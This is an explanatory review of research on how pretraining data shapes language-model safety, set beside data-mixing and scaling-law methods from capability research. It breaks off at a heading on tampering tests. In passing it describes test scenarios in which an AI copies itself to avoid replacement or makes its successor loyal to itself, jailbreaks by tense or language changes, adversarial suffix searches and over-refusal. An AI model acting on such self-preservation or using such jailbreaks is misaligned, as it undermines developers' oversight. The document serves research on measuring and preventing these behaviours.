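# How pretraining data affects the safety of language models, and how to study it as capabilities have been studied

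## What would a science of pretraining data and safety have to explain?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire most of their abilities from text. Developers gather trillions of words from web pages, academic papers and computer code, and train a neural network to predict how each passage continues. Research on pretraining data and safety studies how the choice of text affects the harm a finished model can cause: what information about weapons it can give a user, which requests it complies with, and how it acts when a company lets it work unsupervised. Research on data and capabilities is older, and its fitted formulas, called scaling laws, let researchers forecast some results before they train a model. Almost no comparable forecasts exist for safety. Most of the safety experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and used open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters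 (the adjustable numbers in the network), so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to the largest commercial systems.

### How text becomes an assistant

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries. The whole body of training text is called the corpus, and the data mixture is the proportion of it that comes from each source, such as web pages, code and papers. At every position in the corpus, the network assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The loss would be 0.69 if the network always gave the right token a probability of one half, and 0 if it predicted every token with certainty. Training makes many small changes to the network's parameters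 to lower the loss.

Most developers do not publish their corpora. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, observe that even the strongest openly released models typically come without the data, code and recipes behind them. Evidence about data therefore leans on a few fully documented families, and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is among the best described. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started from 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules, including a blocklist of spam and adult sites, cut these to 38.8 billion, and the removal of duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the pages by topic and quality, dropped the worst and repeated the best up to seven times. The 7-billion-parameter model went through these stages:

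| Stage | Tokens | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | Web pages (76%), academic PDFs (14%), code (7%), small shares of mathematics and encyclopedias |
| Midtraining | 100 billion | Code (20%), mathematics (19%), questions and answers (14%), worked reasoning (8%), instructions (6%), the rest filtered web pages and PDFs |
| Long-context extension, counted here with midtraining | 50 billion | Long documents mixed with midtraining data |
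| Post-training | about 45 billion | Model answers, ranked pairs of answers, problems with checkable solutions |

The last figure covers the whole Olmo 3 family and comes from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which tallies the data used to train several open models. By these counts, post-training accounts for less than 1% of the tokens.

A base model is a language model before post-training. It continues text and has no settled role, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a list of further questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant in several steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good replies. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and receives a reward for those that pass a check.

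Training stages overlap, and developers divide the work between them differently. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training, so the Olmo 3 base model has already seen a good deal of assistant-like text. Xu and colleagues took finished models that had trained on 15 trillion tokens and continued pretraining them, with images and audio added, before post-training began. This phase lasted 4 trillion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion for the 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers who report a finding about "pretraining data" therefore have to specify which of these phases the data entered.

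### Four kinds of safety property

A safety property is a measurable feature of a model that is relevant to harm. Four kinds recur in this research, and each can change without the others changing.

Dangerous knowledge is information that would help someone do serious damage. A model that can correctly answer expert questions about making a virus more transmissible has such knowledge, even if it would refuse to share it.

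Researchers measure compliance with harmful requests by sending a model a fixed set of prompts, such as the 520 in AdvBench, and calculating the share it complies with, called the attack success rate. A model may have a high attack success rate but pose little practical danger if it hasn't learned enough to give useful answers.

A model's disposition is what it tends to choose in a given kind of situation, as distinct from what it is able to do. Suppose a model that runs a firm's computer systems learns from a memo that the firm will replace it tomorrow. It could hand over its work or try to copy itself elsewhere. A test of whether the model refuses harmful requests would miss this difference, because no user has asked for anything harmful. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems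 behave. Extra synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about misbehaving AI increased misaligned behaviour.

Resistance to attack and tampering is how well a model's good behaviour holds up when someone tries to break it. An attack works through the prompt, while tampering changes the model's parameters, which anyone can do once a developer has released them. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of both. Users have got past safety training by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the examples are entirely harmless.

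One change to the corpus can help on one of these counts and hurt on another, because they depend on the text in different ways. If a developer deletes every document about nerve agents, the model will know less about them, as intended. But it will also lose the text that could have taught it to recognise a disguised question about nerve agents, so it may comply more readily, and a user who pastes in the missing chemistry may get more help than before. If a developer instead adds thousands of documents explaining in detail why certain requests are dangerous, refusals may improve while the explanations supply the dangerous knowledge.

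Ordinary choices made to improve capability can also affect safety. Ettinger and colleagues chose their data mixture to raise scores on mathematics, code and general knowledge, with medical and laboratory knowledge among the priorities. The resulting mixture gave science and software a much larger share of the web text. This may well have increased the model's dangerous knowledge along with its other scientific knowledge, but none of the six groups of tasks in their base-model test suite measures harm, so the scores could not have shown such an increase.

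### The case against fixing it afterwards

Developers mostly deal with unwanted behaviour after they have trained the base model. Biderman and colleagues compare this to film crews who leave problems on set to "fix it in post". Their example is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias unchanged. Biderman and colleagues see the same weakness in safety fine-tuning, which is why changing the tense of a request can defeat it. They accept that such methods work, but object that without a theory nobody can anticipate the failures, and that a remedy that works at one scale gives little guidance at the next.

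They want researchers to study training as a process that unfolds over time, and they propose judging progress by three abilities, each of which requires the one before it.

The least demanding is *predicting* training, which means forecasting a property of the model from the training set-up before the run ends, and ideally before it starts. Researchers can already do this for loss. For safety, it would mean using a data mixture and a few small runs to forecast, say, the attack success rate of a 13-billion-parameter model.

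*Intervening* means noticing during training that a model is developing a problem and changing the rest of the run to correct it. Biderman and colleagues use the example of memorisation, where models reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Earlier work by Biderman and others found that a large model's partly trained checkpoints predicted what it would memorise better than smaller, fully trained models did. With accurate enough forecasts, a developer could change the remaining data before the model memorised private text. The forecasts were not accurate enough for this, and the problem remains open.

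The hardest task is *designing* training, which means choosing the desired properties in advance and then constructing a procedure that reliably produces them. For example, a developer might want an image model to show women in each profession at the rate recorded in US labour statistics. Matching the training pictures to that rate does not produce this result, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does. If a single proportion is this hard to design, a disposition such as honesty under pressure is unlikely to be easier.

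Biderman and colleagues add that the three abilities are signs of understanding and cannot replace it, since a fitted curve can predict a property whose causes nobody knows. By this measure, Tice and colleagues have made a solid start. They show that a certain kind of text changes a certain score at one model size, but their result can't yet be used to calculate how much text a different model would need.

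The position paper makes a weaker case for pretraining in particular. Its evidence shows that current post-training is brittle, but not that safeguards from the pretraining corpus are sturdier. Only experiments that attack both kinds of safeguard can settle that question.

### Same training score, different behaviour

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar position from theory. It starts from underspecification, meaning that many settings of the parameters fit the training data equally well but compute their outputs in different ways. For example, two models might refuse every harmful request in their training set, one because it has learned to recognise harm and the other because it reacts to words such as "bomb" and "poison". Tests drawn from familiar situations cannot tell these models apart, but they will respond differently to a dangerous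 request that avoids those words. The paper argues that patterns in the data shape the algorithms inside the network, and that these algorithms determine how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

They go on to argue that even data which single out the intended behaviour as the best solution may not produce it. The argument uses singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for systems such as neural networks. Compare a simple solution U that fits the data slightly worse with a complex solution V that fits them best. Write δ for the extra loss of U and κ for the extra complexity of V, where complexity is a quantity called the local learning coefficient, lower for solutions that occupy a broad, flat region of parameter space. After n training examples the odds between them are approximately

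log (probability of U / probability of V) ≈ κ · log n − δ · n

The first term favours the simple solution and grows slowly, while the second favours the accurate one and grows in proportion to the data. The shortcut, U, is therefore favoured while n / log n is less than κ/δ. For example, if κ = 2 and δ = 0.001, it is favoured until about 19,800 examples. If it adds only a tenth as much loss (δ = 0.0001), it is favoured until about 248,000. This matters for safety because many safety failures occur in rare cases, and a shortcut that fails only in rare cases adds very little to the average loss.

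The formula describes Bayesian inference, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which may not follow it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which it roughly did. Small transformers (the usual network design for language models) learning linear regression approached a simpler solution first and a more complex one later. But the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one had memorised its examples. It is a further assumption that simple solutions to the problem of good conduct will be the bad ones. This is somewhat plausible, because human values have many exceptions and edge cases that a simple solution would miss.

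The argument also applies beyond pretraining. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and learning from human feedback also work by shaping the data distribution, so an assistant can learn a shortcut during these stages as easily as during pretraining.

### The case for post-training

A developer could accept most of this and still focus its safety work on post-training. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves call its methods surprisingly effective. It may override whatever tendencies the base model has. The effects that Tice and colleagues measured shrank after post-training, though they did not vanish. Filtering also cannot replace post-training for developers who want to use all the available data, since that data will inevitably include unsafe text, as *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) notes.

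Pretraining also takes much longer to redo than post-training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine. Those nine days included 36 hours in which Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning in parallel. A team that discovers a new failure after release can redo post-training within days, but correcting a mistake in the corpus takes weeks because training has to start over. Post-training is also growing. The same group later ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, using roughly a ninth of the processor time of the original pretraining run.

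Biderman and colleagues consider the wish for quick remedies legitimate and would keep such remedies alongside work on training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond with the history of steam engines, which engineers built by tinkering until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and safety required thermodynamics. The comparison supports the need for theory in general but gives no reason to think the theory should be about pretraining data.

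Researchers can measure whether post-training overrides the base model. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports an experiment on models that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were either ordinary web text or safety-related text. The models then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Those last pretraining tokens still affected how much preference optimisation reduced the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a single pass through 219 million tokens of safety text reproduced most of the effect. Capability researchers already run this kind of check routinely. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their candidate base models to see whether gains from midtraining data survived. Claims that a corpus makes models safer need the same check, against a model that had the same post-training but was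 not trained on the corpus.

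## What does research on capabilities know about pretraining data, and how did it find out?

Capability researchers also compare models that differ only in their data, but this took time to become standard practice. Researchers with a new method for cleaning or selecting text would often train a model on the result and compare its benchmark scores with those of earlier models. The earlier models might also have had a different architecture or less training compute, so a higher score could have come from any of these differences. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) describes this problem and provides a public test-bed that removes it.

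### The controlled data experiment

DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a contest that holds everything fixed except the corpus. Participants choose which documents to keep from a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In one branch, they may also add text from elsewhere. They then train a standard transformer with the organisers' code and settings and run it on 53 tests, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on academic and professional subjects. The contest has five scales. The smallest is a 412-million-parameter model trained on 8.2 billion tokens, which takes about 26 hours on one H100, a common data-centre processor. The largest is a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 276 billion tokens, which takes about 7,300 hours.

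Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments in this way and found that some mundane choices mattered. Many open corpora use the plain text that Common Crawl supplies with its pages. Extracting the text afresh with better software raised scores on a core set of 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points. The choice of quality filter, a small model that scores each document so that researchers can discard the worst, also had a large effect. At 7 billion parameters, MMLU scores ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the filter. The best filter was a simple classifier based on pairs of adjacent words, while human judgements of quality were of limited use for finding good training text. Human judgement may be just as limited for finding text that makes a model safe.

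Few teams have the compute to train a 7-billion-parameter model for every idea, so they use proxy models, which are small models trained to predict how a data choice will affect a large one. Li and colleagues tested this practice on ten ways of building a corpus, comparing scores at three smaller sizes with scores at 6.9 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.84 for models with 412 million parameters, 0.96 for 1.4 billion and 0.98 for 2.8 billion, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

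Even when the correlation is high, small experiments can misrank the few best corpora, which are the ones a developer has to choose among. To count these mistakes, someone has to train large models on the corpora that the small experiments rejected. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this at the Allen Institute for AI in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which fix the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. To save money, they stopped the runs with the second and third seeds a quarter of the way through training at every size except the largest. The experiments still took about 820,000 processor-hours.

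For each of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 corpora, Magnusson and colleagues checked whether the corpus that did better at a small size also did better at 1 billion parameters, judged by the average of ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus for about 80% of the pairs, where guessing would get 50%, and each of these models used roughly 2% as much computation as a full-size model. Some of the errors are unavoidable, because runs on the same corpus differ by chance. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points for some corpora, so a single run on each of two corpora can't reliably show which is better if the difference between them is smaller than this.

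### Forecasting loss from size and data

Rankings give no figure for how good the chosen model will be. Scaling laws do, and the usual form comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022 together with a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size. A sets how large this loss is, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B and β play the same roles for the extra loss from limited data.

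Researchers estimate the five constants from a set of finished runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure. A program starts from thousands of combinations of values, adjusts each one until the formula matches the logarithms of the observed losses as closely as possible, and keeps the combination that fits best. The measure of error gives large misses less weight than squaring would, so a few odd runs cannot dominate the result.

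In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data and corrected the published constants. α barely changed (from 0.339 to 0.348), but β rose from 0.285 to 0.366, and E also differed significantly. The correction changes how developers should balance model size against data. Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations. For a fixed number of operations, the loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to that number raised to the power β/(α + β), which is 0.454 with the original constants and 0.513 with the corrected ones. With 100 times as many operations, the best model is 8.1 times larger and trained on 12.4 times as much data according to the original fit, but 10.6 times larger and trained on 9.4 times as much data according to the corrected one.

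*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) repeated the fit on 245 of the original runs and obtained similar values: E = 1.817, A = 477.8, B = 2143.6, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. With these constants, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens should reach a loss of about 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.35 = 2.53. Doubling the data would lower the loss by 0.08, and doubling the parameters would lower it by almost as much.

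How well the formula describes training is less settled. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the constants barely change across three ways of counting a model's parameters. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* calls the fit relatively poor, because general-purpose regression methods fit the same runs better. It also fitted the effect of data separately for each model size and got values of β mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, although the formula assumes a single value. *Skaling* (2026) tested a formula in which size and data interact. On one set of runs, this formula reduced the error by about two thirds for models larger than those in the fit, but it hardly improved the forecasts farthest from the fitted runs.

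### Forecasting loss from the data mixture

Chinchilla's formula contains the amount of text but not its composition. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, supplied a formula for composition. Suppose a corpus has several domains, such as web pages and code, and domain j makes up a proportion r_j of it. For a fixed model size and a fixed amount of data, the loss on new text from domain i is

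L_i(r) = c_i + k_i · exp(Σ_j t_ij r_j)

Here c_i is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k_i, normally positive, scales the part that the mixture affects. The coefficient t_ij describes how training on domain j changes the loss on domain i, which falls if t_ij is negative and rises if it is positive.

Ye and colleagues found the formula by experiment. They first trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on code and web pages in five proportions. When they subtracted a constant from each loss and took the logarithm, the results fell on a straight line, as they would if the loss were a constant plus an exponential function of the proportion. The power laws used for size and data would not work, because they give an infinite loss when a domain's share is zero. For three domains, the team fitted four candidate formulas to 24 mixtures and tested them on eight others. The formula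 above was about as accurate as the best of the other three and had fewer coefficients. Its average error on the unseen mixtures was 0.037 for code and below 0.01 for books and web pages.

The following example uses invented coefficients. Take a corpus of web pages and code in which

L_web = 2.6 + 0.8 · exp(−1.0 · r_web + 0.2 · r_code)

L_code = 0.9 + 1.5 · exp(−0.3 · r_web − 3.0 · r_code)

Web pages help a little with code (−0.3), and code slightly hurts the modelling of web pages (+0.2). The formulas then give these losses:

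| Share of code | Loss on web pages | Loss on code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.93 | 1.75 | 2.34 |
| 30% | 3.02 | 1.39 | 2.21 |
| 50% | 3.14 | 1.19 | 2.16 |
| 70% | 3.28 | 1.07 | 2.17 |

The average is lowest at about 55% code. If the developer cares four times as much about web pages as about code, the best share of code drops to about 19%. The developer can therefore use the law to find the best mixture only after deciding what the model is for.

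Fitting the mixing law at full size would require dozens of expensive runs, so Ye and colleagues started with small models. They trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, extrapolated the losses for each mixture first to longer training and then to a larger model, and fitted the law to the results. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture they chose matched the final performance of one trained on the default mixture in 73% of the training steps. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use a related method. They train many small models on varied mixtures, use regression to predict how other mixtures would perform, and train a large model on the most promising one.

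### Joint laws and their errors

Ye and colleagues fitted their law at one size and one amount of data at a time. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put size, data and mixture into one formula. Their additive law extends Chinchilla's form with a term for the mixture:

L = E + 1/(Σ_i C_i r_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constants C_i and γ_i describe how much domain i helps. The mixture appears only in its own term, so the best mixture is the same for every model size. Their joint law also lets A and B depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change as models grow.

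They fitted both laws to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and then predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on mixtures that the fit had not included. The average errors, as percentages of the actual loss, were:

| Test text | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Common Crawl | 0.58 | 0.90 |
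| Books | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| GitHub | 1.17 | 2.51 |
| arXiv papers | 2.09 | 1.62 |
| Wikipedia | 4.45 | 2.09 |

The two laws have similar average errors (1.39% and 1.30%), but the additive law's error is 14 times larger for Wikipedia than for C4. An accurate forecast for ordinary web text is therefore weak evidence that a forecast for a specialised domain will be accurate, and much of the text relevant to safety is specialised.

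Shukor and colleagues found that 10 to 20 different mixtures are enough to fit the laws. Their small runs together still used about four times as much computation as the 7-billion-parameter test run, so the method saves computation only when the final model is much larger or when a team reuses the fit. They picked one mixture to minimise the loss on a small, high-quality dataset normally used in post-training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 25% for one trained on the corpus's default proportions, but it did slightly worse on a harder set of science questions.

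Later work has applied such laws to larger models. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) used its law to choose data mixtures for models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token. It reports higher benchmark accuracy than earlier methods, with less computation.

### Why the laws might hold

A fitted curve may fail outside the range of its data, and explaining its shape would help show where. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, build such an explanation from an existing idea about single corpora. In that idea, knowledge consists of separate skills, and the k-th most common skill appears with frequency proportional to k^−s, for some s greater than 1. A model with room for N skills learns the N most common ones. The skills it leaves out add a loss proportional to N^−(s−1), which has the same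 form as the model-size term in Chinchilla's scaling law.

Dai and Zheng extend this to several domains. They assume that domains share their common skills, such as grammar and basic arithmetic, and differ in their rare ones. Rare skills from different domains then compete for the model's limited capacity. If a developer raises the share of code, rare programming skills become more frequent and may displace rare medical ones, even if the number of medical documents stays the same. The amount of data also matters, because a model learns a skill better with more repetition. Some domains need more repetition than others, which shifts the best mixture towards these harder domains.

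Their model predicted losses more accurately than earlier mixing laws, with fewer free constants, and it carried over to larger scales. In tests on artificial data, its error stayed low even when domains shared 40% of their rare skills. These results support using the model to forecast losses, but they do not show that real networks store skills as separate units. If the account is roughly right, specialised dangerous knowledge belongs among the rare skills, and how much of it a model learns would depend on the rest of the mixture as well as on the number of dangerous documents.

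### When there is too little of the right text

The laws of Ye and Shukor assume that every domain has as much fresh text as the mixture requires. Many languages and specialised subjects don't have enough, and the same would be true of most text that a safety researcher might want to add, such as accounts of well-behaved AI systems. A developer who wants more of such text has to repeat what exists or write more.

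Earlier research on training with a single repeated corpus found that about four passes were nearly as good as fresh text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) asked whether this limit applies when only part of the mixture repeats. They trained more than 2,000 models of 101 to 805 million parameters, each on a small set of target text, such as German or mathematics, mixed with plentiful general text. The number of passes is the target text's share of the mixture, multiplied by total training tokens and divided by distinct target tokens. For example, if 50 million distinct German tokens make up 5% of a 10-billion-token run, the model trains on each of them ten times.

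In such mixtures, the best number of passes reached 15 to 20, because the general text kept supplying new material. Beyond the best number, the loss on the target text began to rise as the model memorised its examples. To describe this, Sedova and colleagues replace the number of target tokens with an effective number. After r passes over T distinct tokens, the effective number is

T · [1 + r₁ · (1 − exp(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

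where r₁ is a fitted constant. The first few repeats count almost as much as new text. Later ones count for less and less, and the total can never exceed (1 + r₁) · T.

Larger models overfitted sooner, although they reached a lower loss before overfitting. A number of passes over the data that suits a small proxy model may therefore be too high for a large one. Lowering the quality threshold to include more text can also work better than repeating the best text. After 30 billion tokens, models trained on a broader band of good documents reached a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for models that repeated only the top 1%.

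The law extrapolated more reliably to later training than to larger models. When Sedova and colleagues fitted it to the first half of training and predicted the second half, it explained 95% of the variation in loss for German and 88% for mathematics. When they fitted it to smaller models and predicted the largest, the figures fell to 65% and 73%.

### Where the forecasts are weak

Almost all of this work forecasts loss, but developers mostly want to know how well a model will answer questions or write programs. To predict that, researchers usually fit one curve from computation to loss and then another from loss to benchmark accuracy. The second curve is S-shaped, starting near the level of guessing and flattening near the top. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this approach on their 25 corpora. With the same amount of computation, none of them picked the better corpus more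 often than simply ranking models of one small size.

This result is disappointing for scaling laws because, in principle, they can predict when one corpus will be better for small models and another for large ones. In that case the two corpora's curves cross, and a ranking at one small size will always give the wrong choice for the large model. Magnusson and colleagues often saw such crossings, though they found it hard to tell real ones from noise. Ye and colleagues also note that the order of mixtures changes with model size and training length, so they extrapolate the losses before choosing a mixture.

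Benchmarks differ widely in how well small models can predict how corpora will rank for a larger target model. On an easy set of school science questions, small models could rank corpora with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, their rankings were little better than chance until the models were nearly as large and as fully trained as the target. Rankings are easier to predict when repeated runs on the same corpus give similar scores and different corpora give widely different ones, which explains much of the difference between benchmarks.

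The way researchers score a benchmark also affects how well they can rank corpora using small models. Accuracy does not change when a model's probability of giving the right answer rises from 5% to 20% if a wrong answer is still more likely. When Magnusson and colleagues recorded the probability of the right answer in the small models, their success in ranking corpora for two programming benchmarks rose from chance level to about 80%. The same change did not help with two mathematics benchmarks. All the models had at most 1 billion parameters and the same ratio of data to size, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

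*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing automatic methods for choosing a data mixture performed inconsistently, and traced this to inaccurate estimates of how each domain affects the loss. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds that mixtures often transfer poorly to other models or domains, and that the field has no standard way of evaluating them. It discusses safety only briefly, suggesting that mixtures dominated by narrow or biased sources may make later safety training harder.

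Safety properties usually resemble benchmark scores more than loss. A model either complies with a harmful request or refuses it, and a small change in probability can change which it does. Safety researchers should therefore expect the same difficulties that arise in forecasting benchmark scores, and cannot count on predictions as accurate as those that scaling laws give for loss.

### What made the capability work possible

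Capability researchers mainly track loss, which takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly even in very small models. Safety researchers have a similar measure for dangerous knowledge, the probability a model gives to the correct answer. They have no such measure for harmful compliance or disposition, which they mostly study by counting replies.

Capability researchers can use small proxy models to try dozens of corpora with the compute needed for one large run. Safety researchers can also train small models, but they lack comparable evidence that a small model's refusals or choices predict those of a large one.

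With public corpora such as the DCLM pool, one team can repeat another team's experiment and change only one thing. Safety researchers can do the same by filtering these corpora or adding to them.

Repeated training runs show how much of the difference in results between two corpora is due to chance. Safety researchers rarely repeat runs, partly because their experiments often need models with several billion parameters, and a single DCLM run at 6.9 billion parameters takes at least 3,700 processor-hours.

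Capability researchers also test their forecasts by training the larger model and comparing the result with the forecast. Safety research has hardly any such forecasts to test.

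## How can the safety effect of a pretraining choice be measured?

A developer can't tell which of two corpora makes the safer model just by training a base model on each and sending both models the same harmful requests. A base model has no settled role, so its replies don't show what an assistant built on it would do.

Model size adds to the difficulty. Each version of the corpus needs its own training run, and Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 processor-hours for each run at 6.9 billion parameters. Models of that size can't manage the long reasoning and software tool use that sabotage and sustained deception require, so a small model that never sabotages anything may simply lack the ability. Researchers therefore use simpler tests and hope that the results also hold for more capable assistants.

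### Tests of the base model

The simplest test is to give the base model the beginning of a harmful passage, sample continuations and count how many supply the harmful content. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* on models of 1.7 billion parameters immediately after pretraining, so post-training could not have affected the result. But completing a harmful passage is different from helping someone who asks, and a model that can imitate many kinds of document may complete the passage and still make a cautious assistant. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safer either, because the model may have wandered off topic.

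One way to test a base model is to tell it that it is an AI and have it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Tice and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 4,174 scenarios for such a test. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The prompt stops where the letter of an option should come, so the model's next token gives its choice. The same questions work after post-training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, gave finished assistants a similar test and compared the probabilities of the options, since an assistant asked for a written reply may decline to choose.

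A two-option test spells out both actions in the prompt, so it can't show whether a model would think of the misaligned one on its own. It also can't show whether the model would avoid that action halfway through a long task, when nobody has presented it as a choice. Tice and colleagues describe their scores as measures of propensity, not execution.

The probabilities behind the choices hold more information than the choices themselves. If an option has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The following invented example shows how a change of corpus might affect the probability of the misaligned action in four scenarios, with the log-odds in brackets:

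| Scenario | Old corpus | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 (2.94) | 0.80 (1.39) |
| 2 | 0.90 (2.20) | 0.70 (0.85) |
| 3 | 0.80 (1.39) | 0.55 (0.20) |
| 4 | 0.30 (−0.85) | 0.20 (−1.39) |
| Misaligned choices | 75% | 75% |
| Mean log-odds | 1.42 | 0.26 |

With either corpus, the model prefers the misaligned action in three scenarios out of four, so the share of misaligned choices stays the same even though the mean log-odds shift substantially. If another change of corpus shifted the log-odds in each scenario by the same amount again, the share would drop from 75% to zero. Log-odds are also more sensitive to changes in rare behaviour. When the probability of a harmful action rises from 0.1% to 1%, the average probability hardly changes, but the log-odds rise by 2.3.

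On capability benchmarks, continuous scores can be much steadier between training runs than pass/fail scores. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting parameters. On 164 programming problems, the average pass rate was about 7 times its standard deviation between runs. For a continuous score based on the probability of the correct solution, the ratio was 124. A high ratio doesn't by itself show that a score measures ability, since the continuous score on MMLU had a ratio of 348 even though the models were guessing.

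Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, which covers biology, chemistry and computer security, measure hazardous knowledge as the share of questions a model answers correctly. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%. Researchers can give these tests to both base models and assistants, and refusals do not interfere if the researchers read the answer from the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The tests measure factual knowledge better than the ability to carry out a procedure, and a model can sometimes pick the right answer by ruling out implausible ones.

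The format of the questions can also hide knowledge. Madaan and colleagues' models averaged 26% on MMLU when asked to answer with a letter, but 37% when scored by comparing the probabilities of the full answers. A larger model learned the letter format quite suddenly, after about 800 billion tokens. Two models that had not yet learned the format would both score poorly on a letter-format test, even if only one had been trained on the dangerous material. To avoid this problem, Tice and colleagues added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining.

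### Tests of the finished assistant

Researchers give every base model the same post-training, then measure each resulting assistant's attack success rate to find out how it would treat harmful requests. Sam and colleagues used four public sets of requests. They also ran an automated search for each model to find a string of characters that makes it comply when the string is appended to a request. Without such a search, a model may seem robust only because nobody designed the attacks for it.

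Attack success rates from different studies are often not comparable. Minder and colleagues count most attacks as successful if any of five sampled replies complies. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of complying, the success rate under this rule would be 41%.

Another model usually judges whether a reply complies, and its mistakes can be large. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to the 1-billion-parameter base models from DataDecide and tested them on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get round a model's safeguards. By the automatic judge's labels, the models failed to refuse 53% of the time. After checking a sample of the labels by hand, the researchers estimated the true figure at 28%, because the judge had missed many refusals. If the judge missed refusals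 at the same rate in both arms of an experiment, the difference between the arms would only shrink. But the rates may differ, because a corpus that contains many refusals may change how a model words its own, and the judge may recognise some wordings more reliably than others.

Giving models the same post-training makes a comparison between them fair, but the result may still depend on the post-training recipe. Minder and colleagues added comments to pretraining documents, written in the voice of the assistant they wanted. The benefits shrank when the post-training examples no longer matched that voice. A corpus that seems to have no effect after one post-training recipe may therefore have an effect after a different one.

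A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Sam and colleagues sent their models ordinary requests and sorted the replies into helpful, unhelpful, partly refusing and fully refusing. Minder and colleagues used harmless requests that look dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. These are a harder test, because a model that refuses requests containing alarming words can still answer ordinary ones. If the attack success rate falls from 40% to 20% while refusals of harmless requests rise from 5% to 25%, the model may just be refusing more often without being any better at recognising harm.

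### Tests after tampering

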